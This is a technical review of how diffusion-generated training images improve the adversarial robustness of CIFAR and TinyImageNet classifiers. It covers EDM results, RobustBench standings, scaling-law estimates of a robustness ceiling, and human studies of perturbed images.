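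Regularization can also explain why generated data help more against stronger attacks, the observation that motivated Xing and colleagues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found that robust overfitting was severe at the larger budgets and much milder at 2/255. Reducing overfitting would therefore help most under strong attacks, even if the extra images added no information about the distribution of photographs.

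DDPM images do more than prevent robust accuracy from falling late in training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixup without weight averaging prevented this fall, but robust accuracy stayed below the peak that ordinary cropping reached earlier in training. The DeepMind baselines also already used early stopping and weight averaging, so the gain of 6.29 points on the WRN-28-10 is measured against a network that had been stopped near its best point.

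The networks trained only on generated images give stronger evidence that the content of the images matters. Training on DDPM images made the classifier more robust than training on the real photographs did, and training on BigGAN images made it much less robust, although both generators had learned from the same 50,000 photographs and supplied the same number of samples. Overfitting to particular samples cannot explain the BigGAN result, because that network generalised very well to new BigGAN images. Gowal and colleagues attribute the DDPM's success to the quality and diversity of its images, but that does not explain how it could learn to make such images from a dataset too small for the classifier.

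A diffusion model can improve robustness without supplying any new images, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) show in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They added a little noise to each training image, fed it to a diffusion model and recorded the model's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute. During adversarial training, an extra loss term pushed the classifier's features for the attacked version of each image towards the recorded ones. This raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% with no generated images. The diffusion model had again learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set.

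With a million generated images, the extra term raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 64.09%. The gain is modest, since training twice as long without the term gave 63.96%. Huang and colleagues then replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design as its encoder, trained to classify noisy images rather than to remove the noise. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% reached without any extra term. Both networks had the same design and were trained on noisy images, which suggests that the training objective made the difference. Learning to generate images seems to extract something useful from the photographs that learning to classify them does not. The extra term is a form of regularization, so the experiment does not rule out regularization as the explanation, but it does show that the content of a regularizer matters.

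Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images work. They counted how many principal components of a classifier's features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images lowered the number from 14 to 11, while the feature-matching term, used without them, raised it to 42. Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images may concentrate the useful information because these images are easier to classify than real ones. This explanation would fit Ouyang and colleagues' finding that exaggerated differences between classes can help, but Huang and colleagues did not test it directly.

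Regularization is probably enough to explain why the Gaussian blurs help. In the theory of Xing and colleagues, a poor generator helps as a regularizer does, by lowering variance while adding some bias. Regularization probably doesn't fully explain why DDPM images help, because the choice of generator matters a lot even when the training set and the number of samples stay the same.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

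A useful experiment would repeat adversarial training at several perturbation budgets and compare generated images with the best regularization that needs no generator, such as CutMix with weight averaging and early stopping. If generated images help only by preventing overfitting, they should do only slightly better than this baseline at every budget. If they provide information about the input distribution, as in the linear example, their advantage should grow with the budget even when neither network overfits.

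Another experiment would split the 50,000 photographs in half and train the classifier on one half, plus images from a generator trained on either the same half or the other half. Both sets of generated images would make overfitting equally difficult, but only the set from the other half would add new observations. The difference in robust accuracy would show how much new observations help when they reach the classifier through a generator. It would also test how much it matters whether the generator is independent of the training set, as Theorem 1 assumes.

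Researchers could test the generator's built-in assumptions by shuffling the pixels of every training image in the same fixed order, training a diffusion model on the shuffled images, and restoring the original order in its samples. The generator would receive the same information, but its convolutional layers could no longer exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. If its samples still prevented robust overfitting but no longer raised the classifier's best robust accuracy, the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related would be an important source of the gain in accuracy.

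## How much did better diffusion models add?

By early 2023, the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 entries on the public leaderboard that used no outside photographs had all trained on DDPM images. Diffusion models had improved considerably since 2020, so Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and Wuhan University repeated DeepMind's 2021 experiment with images from a newer model, EDM, and kept the rest of the pipeline almost unchanged. Their paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside photographs from 66.11% to 70.69%.

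### What changed from the 2021 recipe

EDM has a lower FID than DDPM, 1.97 against 3.17, though people can't tell their images apart. It is also much faster. With 20 denoising steps per image, Wang and colleagues generated five million images in about 11 hours on four A100 graphics cards, while the DeepMind team had needed almost a day for one million.

The team trained the classifier much as DeepMind had, with the TRADES loss, ten-step PGD attacks and weight averaging. Each epoch covered 50,000 images, regardless of how many generated images were available. With a million generated images, 30% of each epoch was real data, or 15,000 photographs and 35,000 generated images. For most larger sets, the team lowered the share of real data to 20%.

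Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional version of EDM, which takes a class such as "frog" as input and makes an image of that class, so the labels no longer had to come from a separate classifier. For the million-image set, they selected the best-scoring fifth of five million images, as DeepMind had in March 2021. They did not filter the larger sets.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table compares their best networks with the previous leaders, all of them WRN-70-16s. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The scores come from AutoAttack alone, so some differ in the last digit from DeepMind's own scores.

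| Dataset and budget | Best earlier network without extra photographs | Best earlier network with extra photographs | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.11% (88.74%) | 66.58% (92.23%) | 70.69% (93.25%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.42% (92.41%) | 82.32% (95.74%) | 84.86% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.64% (63.56%) | 36.88% (69.15%) | 42.67% (75.22%) |

In 2021, training on a hundred million DDPM images had only matched training on half a million photographs. Training on fifty million EDM images beat the photographs in all three settings, by 2.5 to 5.8 points. The CIFAR-10 network was the first to pass 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy without outside data. A WRN-28-10, which has less than a seventh of the parameters of a WRN-70-16, reached 67.31% robust accuracy, higher than every earlier WRN-70-16.

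An EDM image is still not worth more than a new photograph, because the generated set was a hundred times larger.

### Better images or better labels?

Two comparisons of EDM and DDPM images each keep the network, batch size and number of epochs fixed. On the WRN-70-16, replacing 100 million DDPM images with 50 million EDM images raised robust accuracy by 4.58 points. On the WRN-28-10, switching from a million DDPM images to a million EDM images raised it from 60.73% to 63.96%. These gains are too large to be chance, since five runs of a similar WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

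The EDM images differed from the earlier DDPM images in class conditioning as well as quality. Wang and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on images from an unconditional EDM, with labels from a classifier that was 96.15% accurate on test photographs. The network's robust accuracy was 62.45%, compared with 63.35% for one trained on class-conditional images. An earlier network by Pang and colleagues had reached 61.51% with a million DDPM images, the same batch size and the same number of epochs. By that comparison, about half of the 1.84-point improvement over the earlier network came from better images and half from class conditioning. The split is approximate because the earlier network used a different training loss.

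Class conditioning probably helps partly by making the labels more accurate. Wrong labels should harm clean accuracy most, because the second term of the TRADES loss does not use labels, and conditioning raised clean accuracy by 1.36 points, more than it raised robust accuracy. But both with and without conditioning, the team kept only the images that a classifier scored highest, which should have removed many of the labelling mistakes.

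The results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN also suggest that labels matter. EDM lowered FID by about the same amount on both, from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.89 to 1.39 on SVHN. With a million generated images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 was 3.59 points higher than that of DeepMind's March 2021 networks on CIFAR-100, but only 0.76 points higher on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, class conditioning replaced a labeller that was wrong on about a fifth of the test photographs, so correct labels could help more there than on SVHN.

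### Sampling steps and FID

To test the effect of image quality more directly, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the generator's parameters the same. With too few steps, the sampler only roughly follows the path from noise to image, and the images come out worse. For each setting, the team trained a WRN-28-10 on the photographs and a million generated images.

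| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.848 | 63.24% | 1.998 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.861 | 63.25% | 1.992 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

Robust accuracy peaks at 20 steps, where FID is lowest, for both kinds of generator. Most of the improvement comes between 5 and 10 steps. After that, the differences are small, and several are no larger than the variation between runs. Even the five-step images, with an FID above 35, gave over three points more than the 54.37% reached with no generated images. (The five-step scores may be slightly too high. The same networks scored a little lower against a plain 40-step PGD attack, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test.)

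A second experiment used a diffusion model from 2021 and changed only its sampler. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. The unconditional EDM continues this trend, with an FID of 1.963 and a robust accuracy of 62.45%. FID therefore seems to be a guide to robust accuracy both within each model and across the two, though cutting it by 70% in the 2021 model added less than one point.

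Sehwag and colleagues had found that FID misranks generators of different families, such as StyleGAN and the DDPM. Both findings can be right because FID combines different faults into one score. Changing the number of steps mainly changes one fault, the sampler's error, and FID changes with it. A GAN and a diffusion model can have the same FID with different faults, such as a lack of variety in one and slight blur in the other, and these may not harm a classifier equally. Sehwag and colleagues also trained their classifiers only on generated images, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed in 30% photographs, which reduces the effect of a poor generator.

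FID can be misleading even when all the images come from EDM. Class-conditional images made in ten steps had a worse FID than unconditional images made in twenty (2.477 against 1.963), yet they gave higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). FID compares only the images, so it does not reflect any advantage that comes from their labels. It is most useful for choosing the settings of one generator when the labels are always produced in the same way.

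### How many images does a classifier need?

Wang and colleagues next varied the number of generated images from zero to 50 million, training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. The table gives robust accuracy at the best epoch, chosen on a small validation set, and at the last one. The final column shows how many times each generated image appears during training. The network sees 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 14 million over the whole run, so each image in a set of one million appears about 14 times.

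| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Average views per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 2.8 |
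| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% | 1.4 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% | 0.7 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.3 |

Robust overfitting shrinks as the number of generated images grows. Without generated images, robust accuracy falls by about nine points after its peak. With 200,000, it falls by less than one point, and with 500,000 it doesn't fall at all. The best epoch moves from the first quarter of training to the end, so early stopping no longer makes much difference.

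Preventing this late fall accounts for only part of the benefit. At the last epoch, the network trained with a million generated images is 18 points ahead of the one trained without them. Stopping the second network at its peak narrows the gap to nine points. The rest may be partly due to longer training, since the first network can train usefully for 400 epochs instead of 91.

The first 500,000 images add more than eight points, and the next 49.5 million add less than two. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the WRN-28-10, which they consider too small to use all the images. The training schedule is at least as likely a cause, because a run of 400 epochs uses only 14 million generated images and leaves most of a 50-million set unused.

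Their experiment with longer training supports this second explanation. They trained the same architecture with 20 million generated images and larger batches of 2,048. Robust accuracy at the last epoch was 63.84% after 400 epochs, 65.63% after 800, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. (The reported 67.31% comes from the best epoch of the longest run.) The network therefore had the capacity to gain about 3.5 points from longer training. The gains nearly stopped after 1,600 epochs, by which time it had trained on each generated image about three times. Without generated images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered peak robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

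This means the best results take a lot of computation. Each epoch of training the WRN-70-16 took almost ten minutes on eight A100 cards, so 2,000 epochs took about two weeks. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, generating the 50 million images would take four and a half days on four cards. Adversarial training therefore uses about six times as much computation as generating the images.

### Augmentation and other settings

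DeepMind's March 2021 paper had recommended CutMix. Wang and colleagues compared it with four other augmentation methods on a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images. None of them improved on the usual method of shifting each image slightly and sometimes mirroring it, which gave 63.35%. Cutout gave 63.30%, and IDBH, which was designed for adversarial training, gave 63.24%. CutMix was the worst at 62.81%.

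This result conflicts less with earlier work than Wang and colleagues suggest. Rebuffi and colleagues had seen a gain from combining CutMix with generated images only on the larger WRN-70-16, which Wang and colleagues did not test with CutMix. The result also fits the idea that CutMix mainly prevents robust overfitting, since a million generated images had already prevented it.

Other training settings changed the score by similar amounts. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, added about half a point. With five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points, although earlier work without generated images had found 128 to be best. Raising the weight of the second term of TRADES above 5 lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness further. Comparisons between papers can therefore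 be off by a point or more if only one team has tuned its settings for large generated sets.

### TinyImageNet and a generator with extra photographs

The CIFAR and SVHN generators were trained only on the classifier's own training set, but the best TinyImageNet result used a generator trained on additional photographs. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes, all taken from ImageNet and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Wang and colleagues trained one EDM on these photographs alone, and also used a released EDM trained on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million. The table compares WRN-28-10 networks trained with a million generated images from each EDM.

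| Generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Older diffusion model trained on ImageNet (DeepMind) | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator trained only on TinyImageNet added 1.84 points of robust accuracy, while the ImageNet generator added 9.74. Much of the difference probably comes from the additional real photographs used to train the ImageNet generator, which affected the classifier indirectly through the generated images. The two runs also used different shares of real data, 0.4 and 0.2, so this comparison doesn't isolate the exact size of that effect.

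The comparison with DeepMind's network is fairer, because that generator was also trained on all of ImageNet. EDM images gave 4.64 points more, with half the batch size and half as many epochs. Only the 1.84-point gain measures how much a generator trained on no extra data helps, and it is much smaller than the gains on CIFAR-10.

### The RobustBench standings

The table tracks the highest CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255 on RobustBench and includes the main results from generated images. Each score is a model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

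| Date | Network | Images added to the 50,000 photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10 with TRADES | none | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WRN-70-16 | photographs | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WRN-70-16 with CutMix | photographs | 66.56% |
| October 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million from the DDPM | 66.10% |
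| February 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million from EDM | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The best score barely changed between October 2020 and February 2023, then rose by four points when researchers began training on EDM images. The 73.71% network is still first in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026. All top ten entries use generated images, either in their own training or through an existing network that they modify. The highest entry that used extra photographs instead is DeepMind's from March 2021, which is eleventh.

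Changing the architecture or the loss has added much less than changing the generator did. The redesigned WRN-70-16 gained 0.38 points over Wang and colleagues' network with the same number of generated images. The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, a new version of the TRADES penalty, raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.73% with 20 million images.

Two entries trade some robustness for clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, the more robust of the two, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary WRN-28-10 on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy, so MixedNUTS avoids the usual loss of clean accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every image.

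The MeanSparse method shows why RobustBench accepts outside attacks. It adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. This raised the leading network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. MeanSparse also raised the redesigned WRN-70-16's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the same kind of attack lowered it to 68.94%.

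The network by Wang and colleagues still ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, after a newer attack lowered its score by 0.01 percentage points to 42.66%. It also scores 84.97% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, first in the ranking that Croce and colleagues publish with their model collection.

### Higher scores from 2025 and 2026

The leaderboard no longer shows the newest results. Its latest CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 date from 2024, and as of August 2025 the project's code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Later scores come from papers whose authors ran the attacks themselves.

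Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, both higher than the leaderboard's best. They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and lets the network relate any patch to any other. Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images, and a diffusion model generated the extra images. The best transformer on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2022, reaches 57.58%.

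Huang and colleagues list a lower score, 71.31%, for Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, a transformer that uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Wu and colleagues say their ViT-B/2 beats the best WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters. A score of 71.31% would be enough for that, so the 74.97% may belong to a larger transformer.

Huang and colleagues then trained a ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images. Adding their feature-matching term raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. With 20 million images and 500 epochs, the same term added 1.27 points. The diffusion model can therefore still improve the classifier after supplying tens of millions of images, though the gain was smaller in the larger run.

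*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) questions whether such scores overstate robustness on new photographs. It reports that generated data helped most on the test images that were most similar to generated ones. Training on only the about 1% of generated images most similar to the test images gave robustness comparable to training on the full generated set.

A generator that has learned what frogs look like should produce frogs resembling those in the test set, even though it has never seen them, so similarity alone is not a flaw. Choosing training images by their similarity to test images uses information that a developer would not normally have. Similarity is a more serious concern if some test photographs have near-duplicates in the training set, because the generator could then produce many variations of them. Testing the leading networks on new photographs of the same ten classes would show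 how much of their robustness depends on this similarity.

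## Where do the gains level off, and why?

Wang and colleagues found that each additional generated image helps less than the one before. Once the gains become small, a classifier could be limited by too few images, images that are not realistic enough, a network that is too small, or a test on which a perfect score is impossible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of each limit from 238 training runs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training.

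### A formula for the loss

The team trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from seven sources. Five of the sources were EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps, which gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two were newer generators, PFGM++ (FID 1.76) and Discriminator Guidance (FID 1.65). The training sets ranged from 5 to 100 million images.

Training mostly followed Wang and colleagues, but these runs used no real photographs and trained the network on almost every image only once. Repeating images causes robust overfitting, so avoiding repeats kept that overfitting from obscuring the effect of adding new images.

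Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the loss that remains when N and D are unlimited. The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28, where ε is a fitted constant, not the perturbation budget.

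Because ε is positive, worse images raise the floor E′, the loss that remains no matter how many images are added. They also lower B′, the part of the loss that more images can remove, because ζ is negative.

Robust accuracy is roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss. This is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula for the loss was also accurate on two image sources that the team had left out of the fit.

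### Dividing up the missing accuracy

The formula can estimate how much each limit lowered the robust accuracy of the 2023 record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. The network was trained on 100 million images, most of them from EDM with an FID of 1.82. For these values, the formula gives a loss of 0.737 and a robust accuracy of 70.5%, close to the 70.69% that Wang and colleagues reported. The 29.5 points between this estimate and 100% divide as follows.

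| Limit | Part of the formula | Loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | A/N^α | 0.064 | 4.8 points |
| Number of images | B′/D^β | 0.107 | 8.0 points |
| Image quality | E′ − E | 0.087 | 6.5 points |
| Everything else, including the attack definition | E | 0.480 | 10.2 points |

The last row accounts for only 10.2 points because the line already reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. The published constants are rounded, so each estimate could be off by about a point. The limits also interact. With the same number of images, an FID of zero would raise accuracy by only 3.8 points, because B′ would grow as E′ shrank. Gaining the full 6.5 points would also require many more images.

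No single shortage explains the plateau. The largest item is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images.

### Smaller networks, more images

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the cost of training in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and found that it closely follows a simple rule:

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N\,D$$

For the 2023 record network, this gives 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2 × 10²⁰. The constant, 7,822, is so large partly because adversarial training takes 27 times as much computation per image as classifying it once, compared with about three times for ordinary training. Building the ten-step attack accounts for 21 of those 27 units, and updating the network for the other six. A convolutional network also applies each parameter at many places in the image, so classifying an image once takes about 290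 operations per parameter.

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. According to the formula, network size and the number of images should increase at nearly the same rate when the images are good. With images from five-step EDM, most additional computation should go into a larger network, because adding more poor images helps little. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images used to train it.

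The team tested this by training new networks, and AutoAttack gave the following scores.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 record | 267 million | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, equal computation | 79 million | about 340 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Trained on generated images only | – | 300 million | 93.27% | 71.7% |
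| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 beat the earlier record by 0.9 points with less than a third of the parameters, so it also takes much less compute to run. The better balance between model size and data may not explain the whole gain, because the model's training images came from three generators instead of one.

The largest network was trained on 500 million generated images, but only 300 million of them were distinct. Its training data also included one real photograph for every seven generated images. Training it took about seven times as much computation as training the WRN-82-8 and raised robust accuracy by another 2.1 points.

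The network in the third row never trained on a real photograph and saw each generated image only once, so it had little chance to overfit to individual images. Everything it learned about real photographs came through the generators. This is further evidence that the content of generated images matters, as well as their effect on overfitting.

### How much does computation buy?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more computation improved robustness very little. They compared 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million of DeepMind's generated images. For the best network at each level of computation, robust accuracy grew in proportion to FLOPs^0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise a score of 60%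 to only 61.4%.

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives about three points for ten times the computation, starting from the 2023 record. The two studies probably differ mainly in their supply of images. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, so their extra computation went into larger networks, stronger training attacks and more passes over the same data. They also found that networks trained with generated images gained considerably more from extra computation. Their result is therefore better evidence against scaling computation alone than against scaling computation and data together. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura is an author of both.

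Debenedetti and colleagues failed to reproduce one of DeepMind's 2021 results. Their version of the WRN-70-16 trained with a million generated images reached 59.92%, compared with the reported 63.58%, even though they had checked the released code. Several other groups have confirmed that generated images help, but a gap of 3.7 points from unknown details of the training setup is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

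### How firm is the 90% ceiling?

The ceiling of about 90% assumes perfect images. With the best generator in the study, which has an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a ceiling of about 84%. Both figures assume networks and training sets of unlimited size.

Approaching the higher ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024. Under their formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with almost three trillion parameters on about 45 trillion perfect images of 32 by 32 pixels. The network's predicted robust accuracy would still be slightly below 89%.

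The formula works well slightly beyond the data it was fitted to. It predicts between 73% and 74% for the network that reached 73.71%, although that network processed five times as many images during training as any network in the fit. But 10³⁰ FLOPs is four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰.

The ceiling is also partly an assumption, because the formula has to level off: it contains a constant, E′, that neither model size nor data can reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two other formulas, one of them a plain power law with no floor. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ FLOPs, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% robust accuracy), while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%). The power law's prediction is below 0.56, the lowest loss the main formula allows for those images. The three formulas agree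 fairly well on how to divide a budget between model size and data, but they differ on how far robustness can rise.

The two formulas with a loss floor also give different values for it. At an FID of zero, the alternative version's floor is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the accuracy ceiling from about 90% to 87%. Converting loss to accuracy adds further uncertainty, because the line relating them must bend before accuracy passes 100%, and it may start to bend at losses lower than any the team observed.

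All of these runs used WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' vision transformers scored higher, which suggests that other architectures may use the same images better. Repeating the fit with transformers would test what causes the ceiling. If the attack definition causes it, transformers should level off at about the same accuracy. A much higher ceiling would mean that part of E comes from the WideResNet.

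### Attacks that change what people see

To find out what the remaining error consists of, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network also misclassified about 630 of these without an attack. Three people classified the attacked version of every image and then the clean version, and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

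Attacks often made the object unrecognisable, although a budget of 8/255 is meant to prevent this. One attack made a horse look like a dog. The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

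The team's headline figures follow from these counts. The three people correctly classified an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images. If they would also have classified all 7,371 of the other images correctly, their accuracy is

$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}=90.46\%.$$

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, so the network's accuracy on valid images is

$$\frac{7371}{10000-727}=79.49\%.$$

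On the same valid images, the estimate for people is 96.46%. Even after this correction, the network is still about 17 points behind them.

The human figure of 90.46% is very close to the ceiling from the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both, but that support is weaker than it looks. All three raters belonged to the research team, so they knew what the study was about, and three people are too few to estimate human accuracy precisely. The raters' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they also misclassified at least a tenth of the clean versions. People would therefore have lost three or four of the 9.5 points even without an attack.

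A more basic problem is that the attacker designed each image to fool one particular network, not the human raters. An attack designed against human vision might fool them on some of the 7,371 images that the study counts as correct, which would lower the human score.

The count of 727 invalid images may also overstate how many of the network's failures are unavoidable. AutoAttack found one perturbation within the budget that both fooled the network and hid the horse, but another might fool the network and leave the horse clear, which would make the failure avoidable. Showing that a failure is unavoidable would require searching for such a perturbation and finding none.

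The corrected score of 79.49% is also a poor basis for comparing networks, because the correction removes only images that this network got wrong and so can only raise its score. An attack on another network would produce a different set of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the attack so that it must keep the object recognisable. That would require a reliable way to check this in millions of perturbed images, and a network that could do so perfectly would already have solved the problem of robust classification.

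Invalid images may also affect training. The team shows a training attack that turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while its label remained "horse". They didn't measure how often this happens.

### Is perfect robustness impossible?

A robust accuracy of 100% is mathematically possible on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so the same perturbed image can't come from two images with different labels. A classifier could therefore, in principle, give every perturbed image the label of its original.

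However, that classifier would still label an image "horse" after the attack had turned it into what people see as a dog. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that such mistakes already occur. They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, but networks with proven robustness to changes of that size still gave the original label. A score above the ceiling is therefore possible, but part of it would come from labels that people consider wrong.

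*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a very different estimate of the ceiling. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun estimated how much the CIFAR-10 classes overlap when each image's label also covers nearby images, and concluded that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49% at a budget of 2/255.

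This is hard to reconcile with the attack results. A network that withstands perturbations of 8/255 also withstands those of 2/255, so the best network must score at least 73.71% at 2/255. If the limit of 67.49% applied to every classifier, the attacks would have to be missing adversarial examples for more than 6% of the test images. More likely, the estimate of the overlap is too high. Zhang and Sun estimated each class's distribution by smoothing over its training images, which is unreliable in 3,072 dimensions.

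### Do robust networks see what people see?

Independent evidence confirms that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo perturbed larger photographs and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to sort them into nine animal categories. When the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

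Those perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 30, ten times the limit used to train the network. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 20 brightness levels per colour value, well above the 8 allowed on CIFAR-10. People also made as many mistakes as a comparable robust network only when the perturbations were about twice as large. The study therefore supports the idea of invalid images but gives little evidence of how common they are at 8/255.

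The other direct evidence at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, given a short list of possible classes, agreed with the attacker's target label for attacked CIFAR-100 images. People choosing from a short list are much easier to mislead than people who can give any answer.

Robust networks also make many mistakes that people do not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a GAN to create 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

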